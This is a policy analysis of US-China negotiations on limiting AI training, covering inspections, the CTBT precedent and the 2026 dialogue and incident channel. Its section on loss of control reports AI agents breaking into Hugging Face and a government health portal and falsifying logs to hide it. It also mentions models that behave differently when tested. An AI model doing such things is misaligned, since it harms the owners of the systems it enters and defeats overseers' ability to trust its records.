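China is behind, at least in chips. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading ones. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that if a large lead in AI gives a lasting advantage, the side that is behind may welcome monitoring that warns it of the other's progress, while the leader has little reason to agree to it.

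China could therefore want strict checks on American laboratories even if it worried little about cheating, because its inspectors might learn how the laboratories work. If China gained 3 from that knowledge and lost 2 by admitting American inspectors, C would be −1, and China would benefit from the inspections themselves. Washington would see this too and would try to design inspections that revealed as little as possible.

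Letting inspectors into Chinese data centres, however, would carry a security risk. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses it might exploit. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that weapons technology is harder to inspect when it is closely tied to civilian industry and difficult to distinguish from it. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI chips present the same difficulty, since one cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work.

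Success with AI Plus would make this worse. If hospitals, factories and city governments all run on the same data centres, inspectors checking for illegal training will be examining machines that handle a large part of the economy. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off chips that inspectors can't verify, and shutting down the whole site if necessary. A government that judges AI by how widely people use it would find such shutdowns very damaging.

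Suppose light checks catch 30% of violations and reduce China's payoff by 2, while strict checks catch 90% and reduce it by 9. With G = 10, L = 25 and p = 0.4, China's net gain from a treaty would be 10 − 2 − 7 = 1 under light checks and zero under strict ones. Suppose also that inspections reduce the United States' payoff by 2 in either case, and that it puts L at 200. With the same G and p, its net gain would be zero under strict checks, but it would lose 48 under light ones. China would therefore slightly favour a treaty with light checks, which the United States would reject, and would be indifferent to one with strict checks, the only kind the United States might sign.

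Beliefs can also change during an agreement. A Chinese government that joined with light checks might decide two years later, after a startling American result, that frontier models could be decisive after all. That would raise its L from 25 to 200 and its required detection probability from 0.20 to 0.90. It could not tighten the checks quickly, because the chip-based methods for AI are not ready. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban.

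Careful leaders would allow for this from the start. If they thought there was a 25% chance that L was really 200 and a 75% chance that it was 25, they should use the average, about 69, and ask for d = 0.71. Even a 9% chance that L was 200 would raise the requirement from 0.20 to about one half. This may be the strongest objection to the original inference, because Chinese leaders only have to think that AGI might be decisive to want good verification. A right to leave the agreement at short notice would reduce the danger, but it would also make the agreement less useful to the other side.

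### China's record in the test-ban talks

China's behaviour in earlier negotiations is some guide to how it sees the drawbacks of inspections. The best example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a ban on all nuclear explosions negotiated in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, China signed partly because economic development was its top priority and required a peaceful environment. A government focused on growth therefore accepted a limit on a strategic technology, though it also fought hard over inspections.

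UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the fullest account. China feared espionage and interference in its affairs. It wanted inspections to be a last resort, after mandatory consultations of up to three days and up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. A first inspection would last at most 15 days and a second at most 30, and each would need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's executive council.

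A 24-day wait between a complaint and an inspection would be useless for AI, because a site with 100,000 chips could reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations twice in that time.

China nearly didn't sign because of the voting rule for inspections. The chairman's draft let a simple majority of the 51-member council authorise one. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador, called the question "make or break" and asked for two-thirds, or 34 votes. After bilateral talks with the United States, he settled for 30.

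China also opposed "national technical means", which are states' own satellites and other intelligence systems. Sha complained of a country acting as a self-appointed "world police", and China said it had been the victim of false American intelligence. The final text allows such evidence if it is consistent with international law, a phrase that negotiators understood to exclude espionage.

China supported some kinds of monitoring. It proposed a network of internationally funded satellites, along with about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive. China seems to have preferred internationally controlled instruments to inspectors on its soil or to American intelligence, which it could not match. Its objection to relying on American intelligence may be weaker now that China has many satellites of its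 own.

China's conduct since then fits the same preference. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the country donated two Chinese-made detectors for radioactive gases to the treaty organisation's 2014 inspection exercise. CTBTO's *Remarkable progress* records that four monitoring stations in China were certified in 2017, more than 20 years after China signed. In October 2025 China began certifying two more, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). Neither China nor the United States had ratified the treaty by then.

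The United States behaved similarly when its own secrets were at stake. In 1984 it proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on chemical weapons. When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he would accept them, Washington retreated. By 1991 it was proposing a much weaker procedure, which China cautiously approved. UNIDIR notes a suspicion that the original demand was posturing and that Washington had expected Moscow to refuse. American laboratories and intelligence agencies might react similarly if Beijing accepted a demand for strict inspections of data centres.

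Some American critics read China's record more harshly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls China's compliance with its arms-control commitments poor and says that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against signing AI limits that are hard to check, citing the Soviet Union, which joined the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme. Although that example is Soviet rather than Chinese, it is a fair reason for Washington to want a high d.

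China pressed for lighter inspections in the 1990s even though the subject was nuclear weapons and the stakes were plainly high. A request for light checks on AI would therefore not prove that China's leaders think frontier AI is unimportant.

### What Chinese specialists have written

Chinese writers on AI agreements have generally not argued that China needs less assurance because it cares more about growth. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that rivals need not rebuild trust before they cooperate, and takes Cold War arms control as the example to follow. Dong asks for quite demanding verification that is continuous, independent and jointly designed. Developers would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. They could also use cryptography to prove facts about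 the model to outsiders without revealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Dong writes mainly about whether models are safe to release. A test for dangerous capabilities wouldn't show how much computing a laboratory had used, although some of the same records could help with both. Dong also complains that American institutions write the standards and apply them in ways that protect American companies.

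Dong's colleague Xiao Qian (2026) was more modest in an article before the autumn talks between the two governments. She expected dialogue to help them manage shared risks and build technical confidence, but not to end their strategic competition. Officials may not share these academics' views.

The closest official statement concerns nuclear weapons. In a submission to the UN, China called the verification of nuclear disarmament "notably complex and sensitive". It was willing to have a group of experts study the subject if the group had a clear mandate and worked by consensus, which lets any member block a conclusion. China might well take the same position on AI, supporting technical study while keeping a veto over its conclusions.

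### Three responses to watch for

If the United States proposed a limit on frontier training, Beijing might accept it with light checks. Chinese negotiators would probably offer declarations of large training runs, exchanges of records and perhaps sensors under international control, with inspections only as a rare exception. A growth-centred government that still valued restraint would make this offer, but a government that planned to cheat would also like light checks. The level of the limit would help distinguish the two, because agreeing to one low enough to stop China's own best laboratories would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than agreeing to one that only American companies could reach.

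Beijing might instead reject limits as not worth their cost. Its officials would talk about the right to develop, and offer dialogue or training for poorer countries instead of a limit. This is the likely outcome if the growth-centred view lowers G as much as L, but a government racing to build AGI would also refuse limits. Offering a limit that required no inspectors in China could help distinguish these two explanations. If inspections had been the obstacle, Chinese negotiators should become more interested. If they still refused while the state gathered chips into very large training clusters, a race to build AGI would be the better explanation.

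The remaining possibility is that Beijing demands strict checks on American laboratories. That would suggest that its leaders put a high value on L, expect Americans to cheat, or at least want to learn what the laboratories know. The demand alone would prove little, because a government can safely ask for inspections that it expects the other side to refuse. An offer to open Chinese data centres on the same terms would be a very large concession by the standards of China's record, and good evidence that Chinese leaders were worried about what American laboratories were training.

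## Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026

In September 2026 several heads of American AI laboratories called for slower progress, and Chinese officials publicly dismissed the calls as fear-mongering. Within two weeks they also agreed with Washington to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. By early December neither government had announced a limit on training or arrangements for inspections.

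### The reply of 14 September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Two days later a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about these calls, and about the fear that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger the world. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

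Guo didn't say whether China would accept a limit, and he didn't accuse American laboratories of moving too fast. Mint, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes Beijing as objecting to two American demands, a slowdown and tighter curbs on Chinese developers. If American laboratories slowed down alone, Chinese ones would have time to catch up, so a government racing them should welcome it. The curbs would hurt China whatever its leaders thought about AGI. Guo's hostility is therefore easier to explain as a response to the curbs.

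Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, had already made the argument more bluntly in an editorial that Mint quotes. The newspaper claimed that Amodei really wanted to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", preserve American dominance at the frontier and shut China out of global governance. It added that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, using that danger as a reason to include China rather than to slow down.

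Whether a slowdown would contain China depends on its form. Suppose an American laboratory trains its largest model with ten times as much compute as a Chinese rival, and both quadruple their compute every year. If they agree to double it each year instead, the American lead stays at ten to one. If they agree to a fixed ceiling, the Chinese laboratory can catch up, provided it can get the chips. Amodei asked for slower growth, and American export controls restrict the chips, so the editors' concern about containment was reasonable, even if they were wrong about his motives.

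Washington did not support a slowdown either. Mint reports that on the same Monday, President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the United States had to beat China and that the fears about AI were a "hoax". Because the American executives were asking for something their own government opposed, Beijing could dismiss the idea without turning down an official offer.

### The September summit

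China and the United States had been planning talks on AI since May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them, as Guo confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration.

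On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing accepted during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

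*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the accounts of the agreement that the two governments published. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the same purpose, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents".

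Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump uses it for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The American wording therefore does not mean that the two governments agreed to discuss such systems. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and kept using its own.

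The leaders' remarks on slowing down were further apart. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (both remarks are in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, but did not say that China wanted to leave the technology where it was. Trump said at the time of their meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

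Chinese officials then described the dialogue as useful but not enough. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo replied that China was willing to continue it and that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further, saying that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", though he gave no example of such a rule (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

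### What the channel would carry

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November that The Straits Times covered. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to have a direct channel for serious incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he had earlier named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects.

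In an exchange of testing practice, American and Chinese specialists could explain to each other how they check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Neither side would have to hand over a model or its results. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested discussing how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Progress on either would help with any later treaty that relied on tests.

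The incident channel needs more preparation than the announcements suggest. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. An AI agent that broke into websites in either country would probably trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

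Such a channel would be a very weak check on secret training. Suppose a secret run has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that crosses a border, and the government responsible reports half of such accidents. The channel would then expose the run 5% of the time. If ordinary intelligence work has a 30% chance of catching the run, adding the channel would raise that to about 34% (1 − 0.7 × 0.95). The real gain would probably be smaller, since a government hiding a run would be especially reluctant to report an accident it caused.

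The reporting rules that Triolo describes could matter more in the long run, because they would create records that inspectors could ask to see. The safety supervision system that the Third Plenum called for would do the same.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. The interim rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, including chips they rent in overseas data centres, and increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

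Renting machines in a third country is one way to evade a limit on training, so rules restricting such rentals could also help verify a limit. To enforce them, American officials would have to find out who rents the chips, and would learn something about Chinese training abroad in the process. China has no comparable control over the American laboratories' suppliers. From Beijing's point of view, Washington is already limiting Chinese training and monitoring part of it, without accepting any limit itself.

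Xi did not let the chip rule disrupt his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, held alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reported that he asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to the Chinese readout, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when that article appeared, so the American version comes from Trump's and Bessent's remarks to reporters.

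Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He described the agreement in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as meaning that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The broader version would require a person to approve each drone strike, while the narrower one would let a commander launch an operation and leave the individual strikes to machines.

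The Chinese statements quoted in these reports mention human control of AI in general, but no agreement on human control of military decisions. China may well have agreed to this, since it accepted a similar sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024. The promise would be almost impossible to check, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets, and the difference may be a software setting. Two governments that distrust each other can easily make such a promise, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a limit that needed inspectors.

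Trump's remarks were hard to reconcile. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) adds that at a White House press conference he both promised "joint guardrails" and declared that "whoever wins SI wins". He may have meant parallel national rules instead of global ones, but he gave no details.

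In that last remark, the American president stated the belief in a decisive advantage. Under the earlier formula, this belief should make him ask for very good verification of any limit. But he also thinks his country is well ahead, so he prefers no limit. Xi has made no comparable public statement, and has less reason to make one while China is behind.

As of early December, Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026), American officials have made AI one of the summit's three main subjects, treating it mostly as a matter of innovation. The investors' article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the subjects for the two presidents. It also reports that new Chinese export controls on some walking robots will take effect on 29 December, with restrictions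 on selected AI and biotechnology products expected to follow.

### What the two governments agreed

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September, as the SI Dialogue | Agreed in September, as the AI Dialogue |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed; threshold and staffing unknown | Agreed; threshold and staffing unknown |
| Testing practice | Bessent expected an exchange | General support for cooperation on AI safety |
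| Human control | People involved in military decisions, in two versions | AI always under human control, with no mention of the military |
| Limit on training | None announced | None announced |
| Inspections | None announced | None announced |

Only the dialogue and the channel appear in both governments' written accounts. The reports of the November meeting do not describe the testing exchange as completed, so it was still only expected.

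The modest result is weak evidence that Beijing blocked anything larger, because specialists in both countries had advised against trying for more. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026) recommended a technical exchange that would involve no negotiations and leave out export controls. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects such as safety evaluation and incident reporting. In October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable way to think about AI yet. He answered, "The short answer is no", citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of data.

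### Loss of control as a reason for checks

Chinese leaders spoke about human control at almost every stage of these talks. The phrase appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, though not in the 2025 action plan. Xi used it in Washington and Shenzhen, and Wang used it in October. The phrase is broad, and could mean that an officer approves a strike, that a model can't escape its developer, or that the Party keeps control over what chatbots tell people.

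China's internet regulator was more specific in the latest version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the September Bloomberg report carried by Mint. The regulator warned that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to scale, and stressed the need to monitor whether progress might outrun human expectations and the ability to keep control. Concern about losing control of AI predates the quarrel with Amodei. In the framework's first version, from September 2024, Chinese experts listed the possibility that AI would copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people.

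The risk of AI agents escaping control gives Beijing a reason for checks that doesn't depend on who wins the race. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Similar agents could just as easily have entered a Chinese hospital's network. Even a Chinese official who thought AGI was a fantasy would want to know what American laboratories were testing and how well they had contained it.

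This worry calls for different checks from those in an arms-control treaty. Chinese officials would want prompt warnings, honest test results and proof that a laboratory had isolated its experiments. Counting chips would matter less, because a dangerous agent need not come from the largest training run. The incident channel suits this worry much better than it suits a fear of secret superintelligence.

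Nuclear safety offers a precedent. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until radiation had set off alarms in Sweden. Within months, governments signed a convention that requires countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others, but gives nobody the right to inspect reactors. Unlike Chernobyl, an AI accident may leave nothing that a neighbouring country can recognise. If Beijing is serious about the risk of losing control of AI, it has reason to ask eventually for more than notification.

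### The three predicted responses

Of the possible responses, Beijing's conduct came closest to treating limits as not worthwhile. Its officials talked about open development and offered a dialogue. But nobody who could bind American laboratories offered China a limit, so it never had to choose between refusing one and accepting one with light checks. Guo rejected an idea from American executives that the American president also rejected.

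Beijing did not publicly demand strict checks on American laboratories, though September was a good time to do so. American executives had said that their own technology was moving too fast, and American AI agents had broken into outside systems. Beijing could have asked for inspectors in California, expecting Washington to refuse. The lack of such a demand is mild evidence that Chinese leaders are not very afraid of what those laboratories might secretly build.

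But three other explanations fit the same conduct about as well:

- Distrust of American motives. If Chinese leaders believed that any slowdown written in America would end with China behind, they would reject it even if they thought AGI was decisive. The Global Times editorial makes this argument, and the laboratories' calls for curbs on China gave it support.
- The chip dispute. A limit on training would come on top of controls that already hold Chinese companies back. Beijing would not want to accept it, or even to discuss it, before getting some relief. Washington kept export controls out of the September talks and then tightened them in November.
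- Bargaining. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump is Xi's "best option" for stopping further controls. With a president who calls fears about AI a hoax, Xi had little to gain by proposing limits and something to lose.

China's recent progress may also make a slowdown less attractive. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily, the best Chinese models were about 15% behind American ones on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% by October. A country that is catching up has reason to let the competition continue, whether it hopes to lead at the frontier or to sell cheap models to factories. Benchmark scores may overstate how close the models are, especially if Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models.

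China's few purchases of American chips are harder to explain as diplomacy. On 20 November Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was building its own. He had a motive for making the exports sound harmless, but if he is right, the American executives' warnings in September had not changed Beijing's preference for its own supply of chips over quick access to compute. That preference again suggests that Beijing expected a long contest, although it may also have feared that Washington could disable the chips or cut off the supply.
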